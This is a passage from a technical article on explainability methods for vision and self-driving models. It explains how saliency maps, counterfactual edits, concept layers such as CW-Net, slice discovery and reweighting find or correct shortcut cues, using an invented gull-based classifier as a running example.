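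Chockler and colleagues also treat overlap with the object's outline as a sign of quality. On one set of photographs, 64 per cent of ReX's region lay inside the outline, compared with 32 per cent for Grad-CAM. On another, Grad-CAM scored higher, with 67 per cent to ReX's 62. This measure is questionable for finding spurious features, because an explainer that correctly reports a network's reliance on the background will score badly. In the same paper, they endorse the view that a good explanation should reveal what the model uses, even when it makes no intuitive sense to a person.

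### Proofs, empty explanations and spare cues

A region that is sufficient against a black mask may not be sufficient against a grey one. VeriX, a tool that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett presented in 2023, replaces the single masked image with a guarantee about a whole range of images. Let $A$ be the pixels in the explanation and $B$ all the others. The label must stay the same for every image $x'$ that satisfies

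$$x'_A=x_A,\qquad \max_{i\in B}|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

In words, no change to the pixels in $B$ may alter the label as long as each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verification program to check whether each can join $B$. The program either proves that it can or produces an altered image with a different label, in which case the pixel stays in the explanation.

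The researchers tested VeriX on small pictures of German traffic signs, among other data. Proofs of this kind take a lot of computing and become impractical for large networks. The limit $\varepsilon$ also affects whether VeriX can find shortcuts. Making each of a gull's pixels a few per cent brighter doesn't remove the gull, so a proof about such small changes would not cover a sky without gulls. If no permitted change could alter the label, VeriX would return an empty explanation, even though erasing the gulls would turn "clear" into "obstacle".

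ReX can return an empty explanation too. Chockler and colleagues note that this happens whenever a fully masked image receives the same label as the original. The gull classifier labels a fully masked frame "obstacle" because there are no gulls in it. If the car brakes on an empty road without gulls, ReX would therefore return an empty explanation, even though the car stopped because there were no gulls.

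A sufficient region may also be only one of several cues that the network could have used. Suppose a real network trained on the coastal frames would label a frame "clear" from the gulls alone or from the sea horizon alone. ReX could return either region. If it returned the gulls, a developer who removed them from the frame would see no change in the label and might wrongly dismiss the finding.

### Editing the scene until the label changes

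A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists Wachter and colleagues among the first to apply this idea to machine learning. They searched for the change by optimisation, without access to the model's internals, and were partly concerned with people's rights under European data protection law. In his talk, Zablocki gives the example of a bank's model that refuses a loan to someone who earns 2,100 dollars a month. The explanation is that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 500 dollars more a month and paid their credit card bills on time for three months.

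In symbols, the method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the output the user asks about. The loss $\ell$ pushes the model toward that output, the distance $d$ keeps the new input close to the old one, and $\lambda$ balances the two.

Applied directly to pixels, this search tends to find a faint adversarial pattern that says nothing about gulls or lanes. Methods for road scenes therefore search only among images that a generative model can produce. The generator $G$ reproduces the original frame from a list of numbers $z$, and the search alters those numbers:

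$$z^*=\arg\min_{z'}\ \ell\big(f(G(z')),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z'-z\rVert$$

If the generator has learned what streets look like, every candidate will look more or less like a street.

The generator determines which changes are possible. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its layout, while its successor OCTET can also move objects. STEEX could darken the road, for instance, but not move a parked car out of the lane. OCTET also lets the user restrict the edit to a target such as the road or one car. A developer could look for a change to the sky alone that would make the classifier output "obstacle".

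The only edits that matter for the gull classifier are adding or removing an obstacle in the lane and adding or erasing gulls in the sky. The table gives the probability of "clear" and the resulting label.

| Original frame | Original output | After changing the lane | After changing the gulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls, lane blocked | 66.7%, clear | 99.4%, clear | 1.2%, obstacle |
| Gulls, lane clear | 99.4%, clear | 66.7%, clear | 48.6%, obstacle |
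| No gulls, lane clear | 48.6%, obstacle | 1.2%, obstacle | 99.4%, clear |
| No gulls, lane blocked | 1.2%, obstacle | 48.6%, obstacle | 66.7%, clear |

Erasing the gulls from the dangerous frame cuts the probability of "clear" from 67 to 1.2 per cent. The last row shows that removing the obstacle from the road does not make the classifier output "clear", but adding gulls above the obstacle does. The table also covers the needless stop, for which ReX returned nothing, because the counterfactual in that case adds a flock.

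OCTET's developers tested whether such images help people notice a flaw. They used a classifier that predicted whether a car could turn right, but obstacles on the left of the road influenced its answer as well as those on the right. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations discovered this. Of the 20 who saw counterfactual images, 65 per cent did, according to Zablocki. The second group also predicted 70 per cent of the classifier's answers on new images correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the first. The groups were small, and the comparison doesn't show whether counterfactuals work better than saliency maps.

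### Edits that change more than intended

A counterfactual image is easy to interpret only if the edit changes just a few things. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes TIME, a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. TIME had a harder task on BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, than on faces. The BDD100K classifier had to choose between moving forward and stopping, and TIME changed most parts of the image. It flipped the decision in 81.8 per cent of cases and scored 0.77 on a measure of similarity between the original and edited images. ACE, which uses the classifier's gradients, flipped 99.9 per cent and scored 0.997.

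The paper still describes TIME's images as useful for debugging, but it concludes that scenes with many objects need specialised methods. It points to OCTET's generator, which represents a scene as separate objects. General image editors have presumably improved since 2023, but a better editor can still make changes that a person overlooks, and the classifier may react to those.

Suppose an editor erases the gulls from the dangerous frame but accidentally blurs the obstacle so much that the lane looks clear. The score falls to −0.05 and the probability of "clear" to 48.6 per cent. The label flips, as it should, but the probability falls by only 18 points instead of 65, so the developer would seriously underestimate how much the gulls matter. With a real network, the developer could also overestimate their influence. If the editor darkened the whole sky while removing the gulls and the network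 was sensitive to brightness, the developer would attribute the effect of the darker sky to the gulls.

Several easy checks can help the developer tell which change to the image affected the output. The developer can first run the network on the generator's unedited copy of the frame. If the output already differs from the one for the original photograph, the network is responding to something in the generator's rendering. The developer can also copy back the original pixels everywhere except around the gulls, or apply the parts of a larger edit one at a time. Another option is a control edit, such as erasing a small cloud from the same part of the sky. If that changes the probability as much as erasing the gulls did, the editing itself is a likely cause.

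### How GIFT tests a sentence about the model

An edited frame explains only one decision, but a developer repairing a classifier needs to know how it behaves in general, for example that gulls in the sky make it output "clear". *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to derive such general statements from many edited images. In his talk, Zablocki goes through the procedure for the flawed classifier from the OCTET study, this time for the output "cannot turn right".

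GIFT first generates a counterfactual for each of many images. A vision-language model then compares each original with its edited version and lists the differences in words. In one pair, parked cars had appeared on both sides of a previously empty road, the buildings looked slightly closer, the sky was cloudier and the dashboard of the camera car was brighter. A language model is given these lists, together with the direction in which each label changed, and suggests possible causes of the changes. It suggested 13 for "cannot turn right", including dense traffic in the left lane and red traffic lights, but also a wet road, many streetlights and a bright dashboard.

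Most of these candidates are probably side effects of the editing, which is why GIFT tests them. It discards those that do not accompany the predicted label across a set of images. For each remaining candidate $c$, it edits images to add or remove the thing in question and measures how much the classifier's output changes:

$$\text{effect}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(p(x_i^{+c})-p(x_i^{-c})\Big)$$

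Here $x_i^{+c}$ is the $i$-th image with $c$ present, $x_i^{-c}$ is the same image without it, and $p$ is the output for the label. An effect of zero means the candidate makes no difference. Zablocki reports an effect of 47 per cent for dense traffic in the left lane, which should not affect a right turn. He also reports a 100 per cent detection rate for the flaw with GIFT, but does not give the number of participants, so the result cannot be compared with those from the groups of 20.

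The measured effect depends on whether $p$ stands for a probability or for the final label. If a perfect editor added and removed gulls in all 10,000 invented training frames, and separately did the same with an obstacle in the lane, the gulls would have an effect of 100 per cent on the label and the obstacle would have none. The probability of "clear" would change by an average of 58 points for the gulls and 40 points for the obstacle, which would make the classifier seem to give reasonable weight to the road.

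The 2026 version of *GIFT* covers artificial scenes of simple shapes, photographs of faces and BDD driving scenes, and it reports unexpected biases as well as sensible rules. The final test is the most valuable part because a language model can produce a plausible sentence about any classifier, and without an intervention nobody could tell which sentences are true. The test still relies on an image editor, so an edit that changes too much can mislead GIFT just as it misleads a person. GIFT can also miss a cue that is missing from the vision-language model's output. A faint camera trace would be hard to put into words, and gulls a few pixels across might be left out.

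Other recent methods produce written descriptions without edited photographs. *DEXTER* searches for text prompts that lead an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate the classifier. A language model then describes the patterns and biases in those pictures. DEXTER needs no training data, which would be convenient for a carmaker that buys its perception model from a supplier. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) translates the internal features that mattered most for a decision into words. Either method could suggest "birds" or "sea" as an explanation for "clear". A developer would then want to add and remove the birds to check the suggestion.

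### CW-Net puts named concepts inside the planner

Unlike GIFT, which produces a description in words of a finished model, a concept-based model has the words built in. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional presented such a system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), in *Nature*. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* outlines how it works.

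Motional's planner turns information about the surroundings into internal features, then scores possible paths and picks the best. CW-Net sits in the middle. It converts the internal features $z$ into a list of concept values, and the final stage uses those values to score each candidate path $\tau_j$:

$$c=g(z),\qquad s_j=h(c,\tau_j)$$

Each entry of $c$ corresponds to a named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The car shows these values on a display while it drives. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

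CW-Net is meant to give explanations that are faithful by design. The values it displays are used to calculate the car's path, so changing one of them can change what the car does. A separate language model could give a sensible reason for braking that had nothing to do with why the car braked. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the CW-Net paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving capability differed from that of leading algorithms by less than 1 per cent.

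The planner with CW-Net can have a similar average score to the original and still make different decisions in some scenes. The explanation describes the version with the concept layer, so it applies to the original planner only as far as the two behave alike. The rare situations where they differ could be the ones an engineer wants to understand.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver and deliberately used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. On the test track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

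The concept display corrected a person's guess about the cause and gave the engineers a better idea of where to look. The evidence against the cone came from removing it, a physical version of the edits described above. The display can't show what triggered the phantom vehicle. It could be the shape of the road at that spot, the car's own speed or something else that often accompanied stopped vehicles in the training data. An engineer could look for the trigger by removing or changing one input at a time, as CADET does with objects, while watching the concept's value instead of the path.

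In another test, the value for "close to cyclist" was low even though the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, as if the planner were taking the cyclist into account. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that investigators later found the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system stopped the car each time. The display had already made the safety driver more careful.

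The cause in this case was a missing input, not a spurious feature, but it still shows why good driving is weak evidence that a model relies on the right cues.

In both cases, the planner works from detected objects and similar data, not from pixels. Gulls in the sky could influence it only if the perception model detected them or if they disturbed its detection of something else. CW-Net would then show the consequence, such as a false "approaching stopped vehicle", but not that birds were involved. To trace the error to the birds, the developer would have to examine the perception model with one of the image-based methods.

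### Whether people predict the car better

The *Nature* paper also includes online studies, which The Rundown summarises. One included nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, using answers from 99 participants and recordings of a person driving the car on public roads. The explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including in surprising situations. It is still unknown whether they would help a safety driver intervene in time or prevent crashes.

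An earlier preprint described a different online study with 120 participants. Average agreement with a wrong belief about the car was 3.37 among people who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who didn't. This fits the cone and cyclist cases, where the explanations helped mainly by making someone doubt an obvious but wrong interpretation.

According to The Rundown, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers also needed time to learn to read the probabilities, and a display in an ordinary car would have to avoid distracting the driver.

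### When the name of a concept is wrong

CW-Net's concept values affect the path whether or not they are correct. The preprint gives the concept classifier an F1 score of only 0.31. This score combines precision, the share of reported concepts that are really present, with recall, the share of present concepts that the classifier reports:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

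A classifier would score 0.31 if, for example, it found 31 per cent of the stopped vehicles and 31 per cent of its detections were right. Rare concepts tend to lower the score because even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The Rundown notes that the published paper's supplementary results also show errors in concept classification.

Such errors make the cone case harder to interpret. The false "approaching stopped vehicle" may have reflected a mistake in the original planner, as Tomov says, but a weak concept classifier could produce the same false report by itself. Running the original planner without CW-Net at the same spot would help distinguish these explanations. If the planner stopped there too, the added layer could not be the only cause of the stop.

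A concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. In a March 2026 MIT News article about concept-based models in general, the researcher De Santis warns that a model trained for performance "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". Concept values are usually probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so they can carry this extra information. For example, a model could learn to raise "close to cyclist" slightly near a certain kind of building because that improves the final decision.

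Suppose a developer gave the gull classifier a concept layer with the single concept "lane blocked" and trained the layer only to reproduce the classifier's output. The concept's value would be 33 per cent in the dangerous frame, where an obstacle is plainly visible, and 51 per cent on an empty road without gulls. The developer would notice that something was wrong with the concept, and the explanation would be faithful in the sense that the label followed from this value. But the display could not show the word "gulls" unless someone had thought to add a concept for birds overhead.

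## Whether explainers find a shortcut that nobody suspects

A developer who looks through saliency maps from a driving model and sees the bright regions on lanes, cars and signs may conclude that the model has no shortcut. That conclusion holds only if four things are true:

- The map depends on what the model learned in training.
- The map marks an irrelevant cue whenever the model relies on it.
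- The frames that the developer examines contain the cue.
- The developer recognises the marked cue as irrelevant and rejects the model.

Researchers have tested all four, mostly by planting a cue in the training data so that they knew what a good explainer should find.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that reports what the network learned should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by comparing a trained network's map with one computed after replacing some or all of the weights with random numbers. For a linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. A method that only traced the outlines of cars and birds would give the same sensible-looking map both times.

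Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran this test on a standard image network, randomising its layers one by one from the output downward. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back, gave nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised, as did several related methods. NVIDIA's PilotNet maps would also fail, because randomising the three layers after the convolutional ones would leave the maps unchanged.

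A method can also fail the test because of the pictures chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with two objects each, such as a shape and a digit. One network had to name the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, as plain gradients did. Its maps marked the object each network had to name and looked different for a random network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same kind of test to detectors, along with one that compares a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled labels.

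Judging maps by eye is risky even for methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues made maps for two networks on pictures of clothing, one trained on such pictures and the other on ImageNet. They compared the maps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The integrated gradients maps scored 0.67, but their pixel rankings were uncorrelated (−0.002). A map can therefore look familiar even when the network was trained for a different task.

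### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps mark a cue that a network has certainly learned. They trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they showed the network skies and bamboo forests without animals, it predicted the animal paired with that background 97 per cent of the time. The network could therefore classify images by the background alone, though it may still have used the animal when one was present.

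They then made maps for 190 pictures with each of 15 attribution methods and measured how similar these were to an ideal map, which assigns all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, still far above random noise. A more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by whatever the same method marked on an empty background, so it partly measures whether a method is consistent with itself. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on it. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.075 on the strict comparison but had the highest score on the lenient one, 0.98.

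Most of the methods marked the background at least moderately. But this cue filled the whole picture around the animal, and the researchers knew it was there, so it was an easier test than a few distant gulls would be.

The paper also tested how people use such maps. Its 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and the saliency maps, then said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model.

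| Method | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model relying on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With each method, most participants noted that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some recommended the model anyway, and with integrated gradients the median recommendation was the same for both models. Participants rejected models with other defects, such as wrong training labels, much more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They can't detect a shortcut that way when the model still predicts the right label. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on maps in tasks where they can't judge the labels themselves.

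### When the user does not know the cue

In the bamboo experiment, the researchers knew which region to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what the model has picked up. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they measured

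$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x+c)=k\ \big|\ f(x)\neq k\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue, $x+c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $k$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training. The invented gull classifier would score 100 per cent, and a classifier that used only the road cue would score zero. The study treated models above 85 per cent as relying on the cue and models below 10 per cent as normal.

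The table gives similarity scores for attribution maps of hand X-rays. The task was to estimate bone age, and the cue was the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, model that uses the tag; against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged image; model that uses the tag against normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
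| Tagged image, normal model; against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the maps can confirm a suspected tag. The middle row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines ordinary images. The faulty model's maps look much like a normal model's with guided backpropagation, but with the other methods they are only weakly similar by the paper's rule of thumb. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods would not alert the developer. This seems right, because a developer rarely has a sound model for comparison, and a difference between two maps of an untagged image doesn't point to a tag.

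The bottom row shows false alarms, in which the maps gave considerable weight to the tag even when the model did not rely on it. A bright flock of gulls on a saliency map would not prove that the model used the gulls either. To find out, the developer would have to erase them and run the model again. None of the attribution methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

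The study also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output for a class responds to a concept, such as stripes, in the model's internal features. The user defines the concept by supplying example pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. But when the researchers supplied only legitimate medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, a developer who tested a driving model only for "lane line", "pedestrian" and "brake light" would not discover that it relied on an unrelated cue, such as gulls.

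The remaining method ranked training images by their influence on the output for a test image. When the test image carried the planted cue, more of the top-ranked images carried it too. However, those images tended to all come from the right class, which could make the faulty model look more trustworthy.

In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the rating fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad and for the ranked training images. People who saw the ranked images also gave the normal model a 3, so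 the images did not help them tell the two models apart.

### When the cue is missing from the frame

A shortcut can also cause an error because its cue is absent. The invented classifier, for example, brakes on an empty road when there are no gulls. A saliency map can't mark gulls that aren't in the frame. Integrated gradients would mark the empty sky only if the baseline were a frame with gulls, and nobody would choose that baseline without already suspecting that gulls mattered.

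Bacha and George demonstrate this blind spot in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unchanged. The trained network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. A developer might conclude from this that the network had used the right part of the picture and that the animal was just hard to recognise.

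Their alternative traces the error to the training images. For any image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters gives the correction that training on this image would make. The method compares the corrections for a test image and a training image, then asks which pixels of the training image the result depends on:

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big),\qquad M=\nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}S$$

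If $S$ is high, a training step on one image also reduces the loss on the other. If $S$ is strongly negative, learning from the training image pushes the model away from the right answer. $M$ is a saliency map drawn on the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map marked the square.

Bacha and George also checked such maps on pairs of small photographs. They kept the 10 per cent of the training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average value and trained the network for one more step. The loss on the test photograph fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10 per cent. The advantage was no longer clear when they kept 70 per cent, as one would expect from a less selective choice.

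If a developer applied this method to the needless stop, it might return coastal frames with gulls and mark the birds. The developer would not have to guess the cue, but would need an error to start from, the training images and access to the model's gradients. A carmaker that buys a finished perception model may have neither the images nor the access. Someone must also notice what the marked regions have in common, which is easy with a red square that the researchers planted but harder with a horizon that appears in every coastal frame.

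### Noise on the object and noise around it

Another approach is to disturb everything outside the object at once, so that nobody has to name the cue. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures of ten classes, including birds, cars, ships and trucks. They added random noise either inside or outside the outline and measured the accuracy, $a_{\text{fg}}$ with noise on the foreground and $a_{\text{bg}}$ with noise on the background. Their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

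$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{\text{fg}}+a_{\text{bg}}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more.

For the gull classifier, the lane would count as the foreground. Noise on the lane leaves its accuracy at 92.5 per cent, because its label never depends on the road cue. Noise outside the lane, if strong enough to hide the gulls, makes it label every frame "obstacle", which is right half the time. The average of the two accuracies is 71.25 per cent, so RFS is (0.50 − 0.925)/(2 × 0.2875) = −0.74. The developer would learn that the classifier relies heavily on something outside the lane, even without suspecting the gulls.

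In the real experiments, models were usually more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but ships and birds were often exceptions. To see why, Moayeri and colleagues sorted pictures by how little of the Grad-CAM saliency fell on the object. In the top-ranked pictures, models were using water to recognise ships, and twigs and bird feeders to recognise birds. Saliency maps were useful here because the researchers could use the ranking to choose which of thousands to look at.

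The same study provides some of the best evidence against judging a model by its saliency maps. The overlap between saliency and object outlines was similar on average for all the models, although their sensitivity to noise differed widely. For instance, convolutional networks trained to resist adversarial patterns relied more on the background than ordinary ones did, which a developer who compared only the overlap would have missed.

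The noise test requires an outline for every object, and it can't tell gulls from legitimate context, such as a pedestrian on the kerb beside the outlined lane. The noise itself may also cause some of the loss in accuracy.

### Grouping the failures

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors and looks for slices, which are sets of images or objects that share some characteristic, where the model does unusually badly. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors without needing descriptions of the weather, lighting or scene. It cuts out each false or missed detection, along with a surrounding region twice the size of the box, and uses a general vision model to convert each detection and its surroundings into lists of numbers. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of similar errors. A vision-language model answers questions about the images, and a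 language model summarises what the errors in each group have in common.

Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX on detectors trained with everyday photographs. For the car detector, it sorted 186 false alarms and 209 misses into 13 slices, leaving out isolated errors. One slice came from airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aircraft for cars. In another, with motorcycles, only 12 per cent of the cars the detector reported were real. The specialists could also define slices themselves. One noticed a dense group of errors with horses that the clustering had missed, and another searched for cars in snow to test a suspicion.

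Not all the explanations were right. For one slice of the dog detector, VISLIX's explanation was that the model had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects had partly hidden the dogs. Some apparent errors also came from wrong labels in the data. A slice is therefore a starting point for investigation, and its description is a hypothesis to test. *GH-ESD* (2025) does this by stating hypotheses about a detector's errors and checking them statistically.

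On the 2,000 held-back frames, the invented gull classifier makes about 150 errors, 100 on clear frames without gulls and 50 on obstacle frames with them. A tool that grouped whole frames might well separate these two kinds. VISLIX would have more difficulty with a detector that misses distant cars under gulls. If a car's box is 40 pixels wide, the surrounding region that VISLIX uses is only about 80 pixels wide, so birds high overhead fall outside it.

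Slice discovery also needs errors to group, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation data often share the training data's correlations. If every clear validation frame had gulls and no obstacle frame did, relying on gulls would cause no errors. Developers can avoid clustering by choosing the slices in advance, but then they must already suspect the shortcut. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, lists conditions for testing pedestrian detection, including night, glare, motion blur and dense crowds. The list is sensible, but a developer following it would not test for birds in the sky.

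### An audit of one named attribute

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) offers a more automatic way to study where a shortcut appears. Despite the title, the method does not find unsuspected cues, because the auditor must first name an attribute, such as "water in the background", and label the images for it. The auditor then trains two extra models on data in which the attribute and the right answer are roughly unrelated. One is a reference model for the original task, and the other predicts the attribute.

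For each image, the method divides the attribution maps of all three models into regions and ranks the regions. With $u$ for the ranking from the audited model, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the reference model, it calculates

$$\rho=\text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\big)$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that a linear prediction from $w$ leaves unexplained, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high value means that the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's map more than the task itself would explain. The method then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns, eight in the main experiments. The "multiple" shortcuts are these patterns, all linked to the one attribute.

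Achara and colleagues used the groups to pick out the riskiest fifth of the test images, which contained well over a fifth of the errors. The evidence that the maps locate the shortcut itself is weaker. The researchers masked an eighth of each image in a set of pictures of water birds and land birds. Masking the regions that the method linked to the task lowered one convolutional network's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for random masks. Masking the regions linked to the background shortcut raised accuracy by 1.3 points but did not narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, perhaps because the rest of the background remained visible.

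For the gull classifier, someone would have to label all 10,000 frames for gulls. Only 250 obstacle frames contain gulls, so a fully balanced training set could have at most 250 frames in each of the four groups, or 1,000 in all. Achara and colleagues had about 10,000 balanced bird images. They suggest first using slice discovery to propose attributes, then auditing them one at a time.

### Methods that propose cues themselves

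Several methods try to find spurious cues without being told which ones to look for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a network's internal features into separate components and uses gradients to look for spurious ones. It needs held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the cue. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts inside a vision transformer and picks out concepts that the model relies on for a class even though they rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. Its examples include the hummingbird class, for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found that models rely on feeders. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

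*S²COPE* (2026) generates descriptions in words. In a collection of skin photographs where coloured patches often appeared beside harmless lesions, the method produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the patches. The researchers still needed outside information to recognise such concepts as spurious, and used labels for the patches to select which groups of concepts to filter out.

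The fairest test of such a method is to plant several cues, check which ones the model has learned and count how many the method finds. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did this with sound recordings. The models learned four of the planted cues as shortcuts. The method described three of them clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind. It reported no shortcuts in models that had none. The result is promising, but planted sounds are probably easier to describe than the mixture of light, weather and camera traces in road images.

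### Confirming a cue, finding one and ruling them all out

The tools differ mainly in what the developer must already have.

| Tool | What it needs | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The model and frames that contain the cue | Supports a suspicion about a visible cue; an intervention must confirm it |
| TCAV | Example pictures of the concept and the model's internal features | Whether the model responds to that concept |
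| Tracing errors to training images | An error, the training images and the model's gradients | Can bring up an unknown cue |
| Noise inside and outside outlines | Object outlines and the model's output | Whether something in the background matters, but not what |
| Slice discovery | Correct labels and validation data that contain the errors | Can suggest an unknown cue |
| Audit of a named attribute | Labels for the attribute, balanced data and two extra models | Where a suspected cue appears and which images it affects |
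| Automatic concept discovery | Usually the model's internal features | Can suggest an unknown cue |

None of these methods can show that a model has no shortcut. The noise test comes closest because it tests everything outside the object's outline at once, but a model that passed could still rely on a spurious feature of the object itself, such as the paint scheme of one city's taxis.

A developer can rule out a strong effect of one named cue. Suppose the developer adds gulls to 300 randomly chosen frames and the classifier's label never changes. If gulls changed the label in 1 per cent of such frames, the probability of seeing no change in all 300 would be only $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$, so the true rate is very likely below 1 per cent. This result applies only to gulls as the image editor drew them, in frames like those 300. The sea horizon would need a separate test.

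## Retraining a model against a known shortcut

Once a developer has confirmed that adding or erasing gulls changes the label, the next step is to stop the classifier from using them. Unlike CADET's masking, retraining changes the model itself, and the developer can do this by altering the training data, the loss or the architecture.

### Changing the data

The gulls count for so much because they are common in the clear frames and rare in the obstacle frames. The cheapest correction is to give rare combinations more weight in training. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $N$ training frames, each of its frames gets the weight

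$$w_g=\frac{N}{4\,n_g}$$

In the invented data, an obstacle frame with gulls then counts 10 times, a clear frame without gulls counts 5 times, and a frame from either common group counts as slightly more than half a frame. Half of the weighted frames in each class now show gulls, so the gulls add ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the score, which depends only on the road cue. The score of the dangerous frame falls from +0.69 to −2.20, and the classifier labels it "obstacle".

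The developer could instead discard frames until each group has 250, but that removes nine tenths of the data, and deep networks need a lot of it. When Li and colleagues tried this on their UrbanCars benchmark, which links each type of car to a background and a nearby object, accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training data fell from 97.6 to 71.1 per cent. Giving the 250 obstacle frames 10 times the weight keeps all the data, but a deep network may memorise those frames.

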